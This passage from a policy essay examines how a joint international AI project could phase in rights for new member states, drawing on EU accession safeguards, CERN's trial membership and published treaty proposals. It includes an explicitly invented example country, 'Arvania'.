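| Hungary and Poland block the EU budget, November 2020 | 16½ years | No | No |

In Romania, a ten-year period would have ended on 31 December 2016, just before the problems there began. A fifteen-year period would have worked much better, which is an argument for the Commission's longer period. But it would also have kept countries such as Estonia and Slovenia, which did not have these problems, on probation until 2019.

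A compromise that allowed a five-year extension would help only if trouble had started within the first ten years. The EU might well have extended Hungary's probation in 2014, and probably Romania's at the end of 2016, since the CVM was still running. It is very unlikely to have extended Poland's. In August 2014, four months after Poland's ten years would have ended, EU leaders chose its prime minister, Donald Tusk, as president of the European Council. Poland's government began to weaken the courts the following year, after an election.

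The Hungarian case is also less encouraging than the dates suggest. Between 2010 and 2014 Orbán's party belonged to the same European party as the German chancellor and the president of the Commission, so the EU might have hesitated to suspend his government's vote. A suspension in those years would also have been only a punishment, because Hungary's most disruptive vetoes came later. If every suspension ended after ten years, a government could wait for it to end. If measures could outlast the probation period, as they can under the older clauses, a suspension imposed in 2013 could have lasted until Hungary repaired its courts, and might have prevented some of those vetoes.

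The earliest case in the table shows what newcomers could lose. Russia had banned imports of Polish meat, so Poland refused to let the EU open talks on a new agreement with Russia until the ban was lifted. Other governments were annoyed at first, but the EU later took up Poland's complaint. Russia ended the ban in December 2007, and the talks began the following year. Poland could only have asked for help if it had lacked a veto, and it might have decided that the meat was not worth the risk if it had been on probation.

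## Which rights could a joint AI project withhold from a new member?

A new member of a joint AI project would want a vote, as Montenegro does in the EU, but it might care more about the project's AI models, computers and research. The founders could delay any of these. After a breach, they could take some of them back, such as access to a model that runs on the project's own computers. They could not take back a research result or a copy of a model, so the order in which they granted rights would matter more than it does in the EU. The main proposals for such a project contain little on this, and none includes a probation period.

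### Why start small and grow?

Governments would share a project mainly because of the cost. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue for a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power that cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own. They estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. They project that the cost of training a leading model will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, but warn that such figures are unreliable. Each new member would help pay, and might also bring researchers, data or chip-making equipment.

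The founders would still have good reasons to begin with a small group. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, looks for lessons in Intelsat, which the United States and its allies created in 1964 to run a global satellite network. They signed the first agreements within two years of the American law that started the process. The United States had kept the talks out of the United Nations, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them there. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the best humans at nearly all economically useful mental work. The paper suggests that a project to build it could give a few founders full technical access and offer limited access to others later.

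Some projects would need to add members to work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The consortium's members would ban such development everywhere else. The ban would achieve little if a country with many chips stayed outside, so MAGIC would be open to every nation.

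### What the proposals offer latecomers

Two other proposals cover membership in more detail. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is a design for a European institution, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an American-led project called "Intelsat for AGI".

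| Project | Founders | Later members | Votes | Probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Perhaps the US and China, with a first group of supporters | Any nation | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized AI powers | Various levels, down to research partner | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| CERN for AI | EU countries and close partners, including the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Full or partial members | Full members only | Not mentioned; no timetable for moving from partial to full membership |
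| Intelsat for AGI | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | Countries and large companies that buy equity | In proportion to equity, for countries only | Not mentioned; votes come with the equity |

The Intelsat for AGI treaty would make it hard to keep a country out. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone, but excluding an applicant willing to invest and obey the rules would take two-thirds. In the EU, by contrast, one government can keep a candidate waiting for years.

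A new member would vote from its first day according to the equity it had bought. Forethought proposes selling this equity in stages to pay for successive rounds of training, not to test the buyers.

The founders would keep some powers that later members would never get. Only founders would hold parts of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and only their leaders could use the kill switches in the data centres. These rules are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would also give every later member a lower status.

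The original Intelsat limited newcomers more directly by capping their combined votes at 17%, which kept the American share above 50%. But those terms were temporary, and the agreements that replaced them in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. Forethought would also make its first treaty temporary, with new terms no later than 2045. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

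The plan for a CERN for AI would limit partial members to low-security work and give full members votes and access to more sensitive models. An existing member would act as "champion" for each applicant and handle most of the talks. The project could suspend a member's vote, restrict its access to sensitive technology or expel it. These penalties would apply to both old and new members, which avoids one of the main objections to the EU's plans for Montenegro. But one ground for expulsion is "deliberate obstruction" of the institution's mission, which is about as vague as the EU's idea of punishing a country for blocking decisions.

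The other two proposals control access in different ways. Hausenloy and colleagues would let nearly every country into MAGIC but select individual researchers by expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks. A country could therefore be a member for years without anyone in the laboratory. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that access could depend on how much money, computing power, data or talent a country contributes. This would be fair to those who contribute, but it would not test whether a country can be trusted, since a rich country could buy extensive access immediately.

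*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that companies develop AGI with shareholders from many countries. This rival approach needs no membership rules, because a government or citizen that wanted a stake would buy shares.

### Eight rights that could come in stages

| Right | What early access gives the entrant | Possible harm | Can the project take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
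| Use of finished models | Better services and more productive firms | Cyberattacks; copying the model's abilities | Yes, if the project runs the models |
| Computing power | The means to train its own models | Secret training of a dangerous model | Yes, unless the chips are on the entrant's territory |
| Revenue | A return on its contribution | Money for a rival programme | Yes, future payments |
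| Staff posts | Training for its researchers | Spying; expertise that goes home | The post, but not the knowledge |
| Research results | Methods its own laboratories can use at once | Leaks; faster progress by rivals | No |
| Model weights | A model it can run and alter without permission | Theft; removal of safeguards | No |
| A seat | Early knowledge of plans and a chance to object | Leaks from meetings | Yes, but not what it has heard |
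| A vote | Influence over budgets, releases and new members | Obstruction; protecting itself from penalties | Only if the treaty allows it |

Access to finished models is the easiest right to grant first, as long as the models run on the project's computers and the new member can only send them requests. The project could limit the number of requests, hold back the most capable models or end access within minutes. Even with these limits, the new member could train its own model on the answers it had collected.

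Cutting a country off could also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a company can change suppliers, but citizens cannot opt out of public services that depend on foreign AI. The Commission was reluctant to let suspects escape Bulgarian arrest warrants, and the founders might be just as reluctant to disable a country's hospitals, so they would also need milder penalties.

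The amount of computing power an entrant could safely have depends on what the project forbids. Forethought's draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that speed, 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 290 days. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, would take more than three years, which gives inspectors plenty of time to notice. But in 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which Jupiter would reach in about 29 hours.

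Researchers who leave the project take their knowledge with them. Staff at the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would work in separate groups so that few of them knew everything, and would promise not to join similar projects afterwards. That promise would offer little protection if a researcher's own government wanted the knowledge and refused to enforce the promise.

Even safety research can be risky to share. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a technique that lets a small model match a larger one. Researchers might develop it to make AI easier to control, but applying it to the largest models could make them much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose checking MAGIC's results before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

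A project could also charge for this risk. European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany, sets each new member's entrance fee case by case, based partly on the risk of "knowledge gain and drain". The minimum fee is about €12.5 million in 2005 prices. A fee can compensate the founders for sharing a commercial secret, but it doesn't make a dangerous technique safer.

**Weights.** Anyone with a complete copy of a model's weights can run it without the project's permission, so the project might never give a new member one. It could instead offer part of the encrypted weights. Under Forethought's plan, two-thirds of the founders (six, if there are nine) would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. If a new member became the tenth holder, seven would have to agree, so the newcomer would gain some control over the model without being able to run it alone. Forethought is not sure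 that this is technically feasible. The project would also have to guard the data centres, because the computers there need the decrypted weights to run the model.

**Seats and votes.** A seat without a vote lets a country argue against a decision and prepare for it. It also shows the country the project's plans, so a new member might attend only open meetings at first. The treaty could let the project suspend a country's voting rights at any time, but a suspension would not undo decisions the country had already helped to make. The treaty would also have to bar the country from voting on its own suspension.

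### CERN's trial membership

The closest working precedent is at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In 2010 it opened membership to countries anywhere in the world, but required each newcomer to spend time first as an associate member in the "pre-stage to membership". *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017) gives the minimum as two years, and CERN says the stage normally lasts two to five years.

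During the pre-stage, a country pays at least 25% of a full member's contribution, and never less than 1 million Swiss francs a year. The share then rises at a rate that the Council, CERN's governing body, agrees. The country's scientists can take part in CERN's programmes, and its firms can bid for contracts. Its citizens can get fixed-term jobs, but permanent ones only in exceptional cases. CERN caps the total value of the contracts and the number of permanent posts according to how much the country pays. The country's representatives can attend most Council meetings, but not the closed sessions, and they cannot vote.

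At the end, a task force visits the country to check whether it has met its obligations and still qualifies for membership. The criteria include a solid base in particle physics, sufficiently developed industry and a long-term commitment to research. The Council must then agree unanimously to admit the country.

Slovenia's path was much slower than the rules suggest. It applied in 2009, according to CERN's *Council Resolution for the Admission of the Republic of Slovenia* (2024), and the Council decided in December 2010 that it met the criteria. But Slovenia did not sign the pre-stage agreement until December 2016, and the agreement took effect in July 2017. The Council set up the task force in December 2023, received a favourable report in September 2024 and approved Slovenia's admission that December. Slovenia became the 25th member on 21 June 2025, according to CERN Courier (2025). Its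 pre-stage had lasted almost eight years. Estonia, by contrast, entered the pre-stage in February 2021 and became a member in August 2024, according to CERN.

Slovenia paid 70% of the full fee as an associate member of CERN, according to STA's *Slovenia to become full member of CERN in second half of 2025*. On joining, it also owed a one-off contribution of 4.1 million francs towards what CERN had already spent on its facilities, a fifth of which it could deliver as work on CERN's control software. In 2026 Slovenia is paying 0.27% of the members' contributions and Germany 20%, according to CERN, but each has one vote.

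Cyprus met its obligations to CERN but still wasn't ready for full membership. It entered the pre-stage to membership in April 2016 and later got an extra year before its inspection. In June 2023 the task force reported that Cyprus had done what was required but that its physics community needed more people and money, according to CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (2025). That October the Council decided that a country in this position could become a regular associate member, a status with no end date. Cyprus asked for this status in March 2024, and the Council agreed within weeks.

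A joint AI project should probably write an exit other than expulsion into its treaty from the start. If the only choices are full membership and expulsion, the members may give full membership to a country that isn't ready, to avoid humiliating it.

CERN's terms are a better model for fees, jobs and votes than for secrets. A country in the pre-stage to membership can take part in the science immediately, but an AI project might want to withhold access to its research longer than any other right.

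### An illustration: Arvania joins in four stages

Arvania and the numbers in this example are invented. Nine founders admit the country to their project in January 2029 on terms that take two years to complete, the same as CERN's minimum. A full member of its size pays €400 million a year.

| Stage | New rights | Share of full fee | Conditions for moving on | Inspector | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
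| 1 | Use of finished models on the project's computers; a seat at open meetings | 25% | Register all large data centres; ban training above the project's limit | The project's inspectors | 30 June 2029 |
| 2 | 5,000 chips in a founder's data centre; 20 fixed-term posts; a share of revenue | 50% | Use the chips only for declared work; repair serious weaknesses after a test break-in | The project's inspectors and an independent security firm | 31 December 2029 |
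| 3 | Confidential research results; a seat at closed meetings | 75% | Report any leak within 24 hours; pass a second test break-in | The same security firm | 31 December 2030 |
| 4 | A vote; one part of the encrypted weights | 100% | Keep meeting the earlier conditions | The project's inspectors | Every December |

If all goes well, Arvania pays €450 million over the first two years instead of €800 million.

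In April 2029 the inspectors compare Arvania's electricity records with its list of data centres and find a data centre that isn't on the list. It belongs to the army and has 3,000 chips. Arvania registers it in June, just in time to enter the second stage.

That November the security firm breaks into a university laboratory through a contractor's account and copies a decoy file. It reports four serious weaknesses, and Arvania has repaired only three by the end of December. The treaty allows one extension of up to six months, during which Arvania keeps the rights it already has but gets no new ones. Arvania repairs the last weakness in February 2030 and enters the third stage in March, two months late. The later deadlines also move back by two months. If Arvania had failed to repair the weakness before the full extension ran out, it would have returned to the first stage indefinitely, with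 an arrangement much like the one Cyprus has at CERN.

The treaty also has to cover late inspection reports. If the inspectors had missed the first deadline, Arvania would have received its chips and posts anyway, because the project could withdraw them later. For the third and fourth stages, Arvania must wait for the report, because nobody can take back shared research. Six of the nine founders must also approve the final stage, so no single government can keep Arvania out over an unrelated dispute.

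Arvania gets its vote in March 2031. The following year, inspectors discover that it has been renting time on its 5,000 chips to a company under sanctions. The project switches off the chips the same day, stops Arvania's revenue payments and suspends its vote, but Arvania's laboratories still have two years of confidential research.

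## Where would the EU model hold or fail in a joint AI project?

Arvania kept two years of confidential research because nobody could take it back. The EU has this problem less often, because most of what it gives a new member is an ongoing benefit it can stop, such as money or market access. The EU's safeguards also work best when conditions change slowly, a neutral body can establish the facts, and the new member has no better alternative. A joint AI project might meet none of these conditions. Researchers seem not to have directly compared EU accession with a joint AI project, so the parallels are inferences from the EU's experience and from AI proposals that no government has adopted.

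### Taking back what a member has received

When the Commission withheld full market access from Bulgaria's airlines in 2007, it limited the danger and gave Bulgaria a reason to fix its supervision. Expelling a country that has copied a model's weights would do neither, because the country would still have its copy and so would have less reason to cooperate.

Copies also spread. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes a model whose developer restricted access to the weights. Someone leaked them a week later, and anyone could then download them. A joint project would presumably have much better security, but it would also attract more capable thieves.

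The EU cannot undo everything either, as Hungary's newly filled judicial posts showed, but it can withhold most of the benefits that countries join for.

Stolen AI technology at least becomes outdated. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If so, a copy of the best American model would save a Chinese developer about seven months, and it would save a country further behind much more time. But a model that can help someone design a pathogen will still be able to do so in five years, although defences may have improved. Research methods probably stay useful for longer than model weights, because developers can apply them to new models.

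The project could still use this ageing by giving new members research results after, say, 18 months, unless reviewers thought the results were still dangerous. New members would get something useful, and the founders would keep most of their lead.

### Does access through controlled servers solve the problem?

The project can cut a member off, much as the EU can stop a payment, as long as the models stay on the project's own servers. In principle, it could keep this control even over chips in a member's own country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party keeps renewing a digital certificate, and others that start a large training run only after several parties approve it. But these features still need years of development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to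 Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think current technology probably has security flaws that would let a chip's owner bypass remote monitoring. For now, the founders would have to keep the servers in their own countries or station inspectors where the servers are.

Controlling the servers lets the project restrict only future use of its model. Suppose Arvania spends a year using the model to design a chip factory and to look for weaknesses in its neighbours' power grids. If the project then cuts off Arvania's access, Arvania still has the designs and the list of weaknesses.

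This problem grows as models improve. A member that could use a model but not read the project's research might ask the model to work out the same methods. Access to finished models could then give that member much of what the project meant to withhold until later, even though it looks like the safest right to grant first. Scher and colleagues point out that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research.

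Controlled servers therefore make ordinary access reversible, but the project would also have to screen requests for help with AI research, cyberattacks and weapons.

The newcomer has to trust the founders too. If its tax office depends on the project's model, a founder might threaten to cut off access during an unrelated trade dispute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring several parties to approve enforcement when a monitoring system can also switch chips off. A project could let its inspectors block suspicious research requests immediately, but require several governments to agree before a country's public services lose access.

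### Ten doublings in three years

Courts and farms change slowly enough for the EU to work with periods of three, seven or ten years, but AI changes much faster. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. If that rate held for three years, the length would grow about 1,000-fold.

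The table also shows a slower pace. METR (2026) noted in January that its original data showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

| Period | Where the EU uses it | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Safeguard clauses | 10 doublings, about 1,000-fold | 5 doublings, about 35-fold |
| 7 years | Limits on workers | 23 doublings, about 10 million-fold | 12 doublings, about 4,000-fold |
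| 10 years | Probation under discussion for Montenegro | 33 doublings, about 10 billion-fold | 17 doublings, about 145,000-fold |

The best public models can now complete tasks of up to about 27 hours. A thousand times that is nearly 14 years of full-time work for one person. After seven years, the faster trend would reach tasks of about 140,000 working years, which nobody could test. These figures extend a current trend and are not forecasts.

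The trend seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the same margin applies to a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of between 550 and 2,200 in three years. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR may have biased the results by recruiting stronger people for the harder tasks.

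Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more serious objection that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. He compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it sounds, because it equals about five doublings. Real work would lag the chart by about 18 months but grow just as fast. Naam also says that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. A widening gap would be a better reason to relax, but the evidence covers only a few months at one company. Even if doubling took a full year, after three years models would handle tasks eight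 times as long, or more than five weeks of work instead of 27 hours.

This makes dated rights risky. In 2004 Poland's government knew roughly what a full farm payment would mean in 2013. A treaty that gave Arvania the "use of finished models" from 2029 would give it something very different by 2032. EU procedures would also be too slow. The Commission took almost four months to lift the restrictions on Bulgaria's airlines after Bulgaria asked it to, which is longer than one doubling.

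### Dates, capabilities or conduct?

Finke considers a similar choice for a treaty that limits how much computing power anyone can use to train an AI. The members would want to relax the limit eventually, either on a fixed date or when they had met some condition. He finds that a date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but is a poor indicator of whether the risk has fallen. Developers who expect the limit to end can also use the time to prepare to race ahead.

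Conditions can follow the risk more closely, but people will try to manipulate them. Finke expects companies with money at stake to meet the wording of a condition whether or not that serves its purpose, while others may try to stop it from being met. Something similar happened in the EU when Romania sought to join Schengen.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Setting the conditions later makes sense while the treaty holds back training. A joint project would keep building better models, and on METR's trend five years would bring almost 17 doublings, so the project would need its first set of conditions before it admitted anyone.

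A joint AI project could tie the conditions for using a model to what that model can do. A member might need only ordinary security to use a model that handles tasks that take a person one day, but much stronger security for one that handles one-year tasks. However, the measurements are too rough to rely on a single number. METR said in January that the upper estimate for one leading model was 2.3 times its central estimate, and that it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raised the results by 28 to 47%. If the treaty set a threshold at 100 hours, a model that scored 75 hours would score between 96 and 110 under that method, which could lead to months of legal dispute over whether it had crossed the threshold.

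Capability thresholds could also keep a newcomer waiting indefinitely. On METR's trend, the length of the tasks that models can handle grows tenfold in a year. A country that spent that year meeting today's security standard might find that the newest model requires a higher one. The project could reduce this problem by publishing the standards for the next few levels in advance and letting the country keep access at any level it has already qualified for.

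The members can judge from capability how much security they need, but to find out whether Arvania has it, they need to test Arvania's conduct more than once. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, but none succeeded in all ten test cases. In a challenge open to the public, several people did so within five days. A country that passes one test break-in might likewise fail against a larger group of attackers.

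Dates are still useful as deadlines for the inspectors. Without them, a founder could keep Arvania out by delaying the report.

### Who would find a breach?

The Commission found Croatia's breach by reading a published law, and inspectors could count Bulgaria's missing aviation staff. A government secretly training an AI model would leave much less public evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that some states might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

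Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job in two. They have to confirm that a member is using its declared chips as it claims, and they have to look for data centres it has not declared. Six kinds of evidence could help:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblowers
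- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Baker and colleagues think each of these could eventually give meaningful evidence on its own. But they think states could probably get around the chip features and devices until researchers make substantial progress, so a project that started soon would depend mostly on people and spies.

That would favour the largest founders, since they have the best intelligence agencies. The United States might tell the other members that Arvania had a secret data centre but refuse to explain how it knew. The refusal would make it hard for Arvania to defend itself and for the other members to judge the accusation.

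Private companies already limit what inspectors can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave METR's researchers extensive access but kept the right to remove confidential information from their report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, because that evidence might have helped other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on the missing evidence.

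A joint project could adopt the same rule, but it would lack the kind of public report that helped Romanian judges challenge their government. People in Arvania could do much less with a report that said only that secret evidence had shown a breach.

Inspectors would also have to decide what to do with weak evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating the suspicious site, and then using more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, the inspectors could demand that the country switch off some or all of its AI chips while they investigated. The EU can also act before a breach, but only when there is an imminent risk of one. An AI project has a stronger reason to act on suspicion, because it cannot reverse the worst outcomes, but it would also make more mistakes by doing so.

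The founders could create an independent inspectorate like the Commission, but the Commission's authority would be harder to copy. The Commission can act alone partly because governments have been obeying EU law and the Court for decades. A new inspectorate would have no such record of compliance, and a powerful founder might ignore it. The EU's aviation safety agency, which inspected Bulgaria but left the penalty to the Commission, is a more realistic model.

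### Would the founders accept the same inspections?

The EU aimed its special safeguards at new members because existing members doubted that the newcomers were ready. An AI project that inspected only its newcomers would miss the most dangerous sites, because the founders would hold the weights, most of the chips and the latest research. A leak from a founder could do much more damage than a leak from Arvania in its first stage.

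Some of those sites would belong to armies and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 leading chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities (about $500,000 worth in 2025). They expect militaries to resist inspection, and would rely more on automated checks at sensitive sites and give foreigners less physical access. They admit that such differences could damage the agreement if countries saw them as unfair. Large powers have the most such sites, so they would benefit most from the exception.

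Permanent inspection has precedents. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States stations two resident government inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear plants, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites worldwide. But the American inspectors work for their own government, and a country may accept its own inspectors more easily than foreign ones.

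Automated checks could eventually make inspection easier to accept. Baker and colleagues describe confidential tests that report only whether a site has complied, so inspectors never see the model or its code. Until such tests are reliable, founders would probably accept inspectors employed by the project more readily than inspectors sent by Arvania.

Punishing a founder would be even harder than inspecting it. Under Forethought's draft treaty, enforcement decisions need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could block any penalty, including one against itself. The EU's Article 7 is almost unusable, but it at least excludes the accused country from the vote. The founders would also have kill switches, but using one would be a drastic response to a minor breach.

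### What can an impatient country do instead?

Montenegro had little choice when the EU told it that the safeguards were not negotiable, because no other bloc offers anything like EU membership. A country that wants advanced AI may have several options.

The country could try to build its own AI, but few countries could afford to. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that a leading training run will cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if past trends continue, and that the computers needed for a run typically cost about ten times as much as the run itself. The country would also need chips, and the companies that control the key steps in making them are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

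Countries in that supply chain can ask for much better terms. Forethought suggests that they could threaten to stop supplying the United States with chips or the machines that make them, to supply China instead, or to start a rival project modelled on Airbus. If the Netherlands were not already a founder, it could probably insist on a vote from the first day, whereas Arvania could not. The project might therefore impose long probation on weak countries and none on strong ones, regardless of their security.

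Joining a rival would be easier than it is for an EU candidate, so the project could demand less as its lead shrank. Suppose a rival offered models seven months behind the project's, with no inspections. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that models can handle doubles about twice in that time, so the rival's models would handle tasks about a quarter as long. Many governments might accept weaker models to keep inspectors out.

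Some countries might do better by staying outside the project. Under Forethought's plan, outsiders that don't train very large models or attack members get cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of its profits and the right to trade in AI products. If Arvania joined, it would pay a quarter of the full fee in its first stage and get no share of revenue until the second. It would have little reason to join on those terms unless it expected the later stages to be worth the wait.

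A member can also leave. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from his proposed agreement, so that members can respond if a country outside it starts to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. In a joint project, four months would give a departing country time to download everything it could, so its access to new research should end on the day it gives notice.

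Harsh membership terms in a joint AI project could lead a country to build a rival project, a risk the EU did not face. Poland could not have built a rival common market if the EU had made it wait longer for farm payments. Forethought notes in its discussion of Intelsat that belonging to a shared project removes a country's incentive to develop advanced AI itself and perhaps publish it. This is a good reason to admit countries early, even with few rights.

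### Resentment and waiting

Probation can also make a country less trustworthy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that controls on chips could attract the same criticism as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets some states have nuclear weapons and forbids them to others. It mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as countries that might resent such limits. In a joint project, a researcher who thinks the founders are humiliating her country may be more willing to pass on a secret or less willing to report a colleague.

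Countries can be more willing to accept a lower status when its terms are clear. Countries joined the American-led F-35 fighter programme in three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid and determined how much technology it received, which contracts it could bid for and how soon it got its aircraft. Governments accepted lower tiers because they knew what they would get for their money. Probation is harder to accept because it implies distrust, but a country would probably tolerate it better if it knew exactly how to move up.

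A patient government might behave well only until probation ended, and the EU's evidence for this is mixed. Croatia changed its arrest-warrant law once ratification was over. Hungary's government also attacked the courts after the safeguard clauses had expired, but it was a new government, and nothing suggests that Hungary had been waiting for the clauses to expire.

A country is more likely to behave well only until it gains access in an AI project than in EU accession, because it may need only one chance to copy a valuable secret. A government that planned to steal the project's methods would pass every inspection until it received them, so its record would look just like an honest member's. Good behaviour during probation is therefore weak evidence that a country with a strong motive to steal can be trusted.

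Fast AI progress gives most members a good reason to stay honest, as long as the next model is worth much more than the current one. A member that copied today's model and lost its access would miss out on next year's, which could handle tasks ten times as long. This deterrent would weaken if the stolen model could do enough AI research to build its own successors. The members should therefore stop sharing complete weights, even with trusted newcomers, before their models reach that point.

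### Rules that could still work

The table lists rules that still work despite these objections, each only if one condition is met. Most combine a point from the literature with an inference from the EU's experience.

| Rule | Where it comes from | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Give new members access through the project's servers, and screen requests for dangerous research | *Democratising AI* on hosted access; the screening is an inference | The screening has to work even when models can do AI research |
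| Share research only after a delay | Inference | Reviewers must be able to recognise old results that are still dangerous |
| Set security standards by capability, and use dates only as deadlines for inspectors | Finke on the weakness of dates; the rest is inference | Members must agree how to measure capability before they know whom it will favour |
| Inspect founders and newcomers alike | Scher and colleagues on the danger of unequal checks; the rest is inference | Founders must admit the project's inspectors to their own sites |
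| Let inspectors pause access for 14 days, after which members must vote to continue | Baker and colleagues on pauses; the time limit and vote are inference | Inspectors cannot depend on one founder for their money or evidence |
| Give members on probation more than outsiders get | Inference from Forethought's terms for outsiders | Rivals must not offer nearly the same without conditions |
| Keep the power to suspend any member after probation | Inference from Hungary and Poland | Founders must accept that others could use it against them |

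The pause would sometimes affect an innocent country, so the project should refund the fee for those days. Arvania pays €200 million a year in its second stage, so a 14-day refund would be about €7.7 million. Pausing a founder would be much more disruptive. Forethought would put half of the project's computers in the United States, so a pause there could halve the computing power available to every member. The members would have to agree in advance whose work would stop first.
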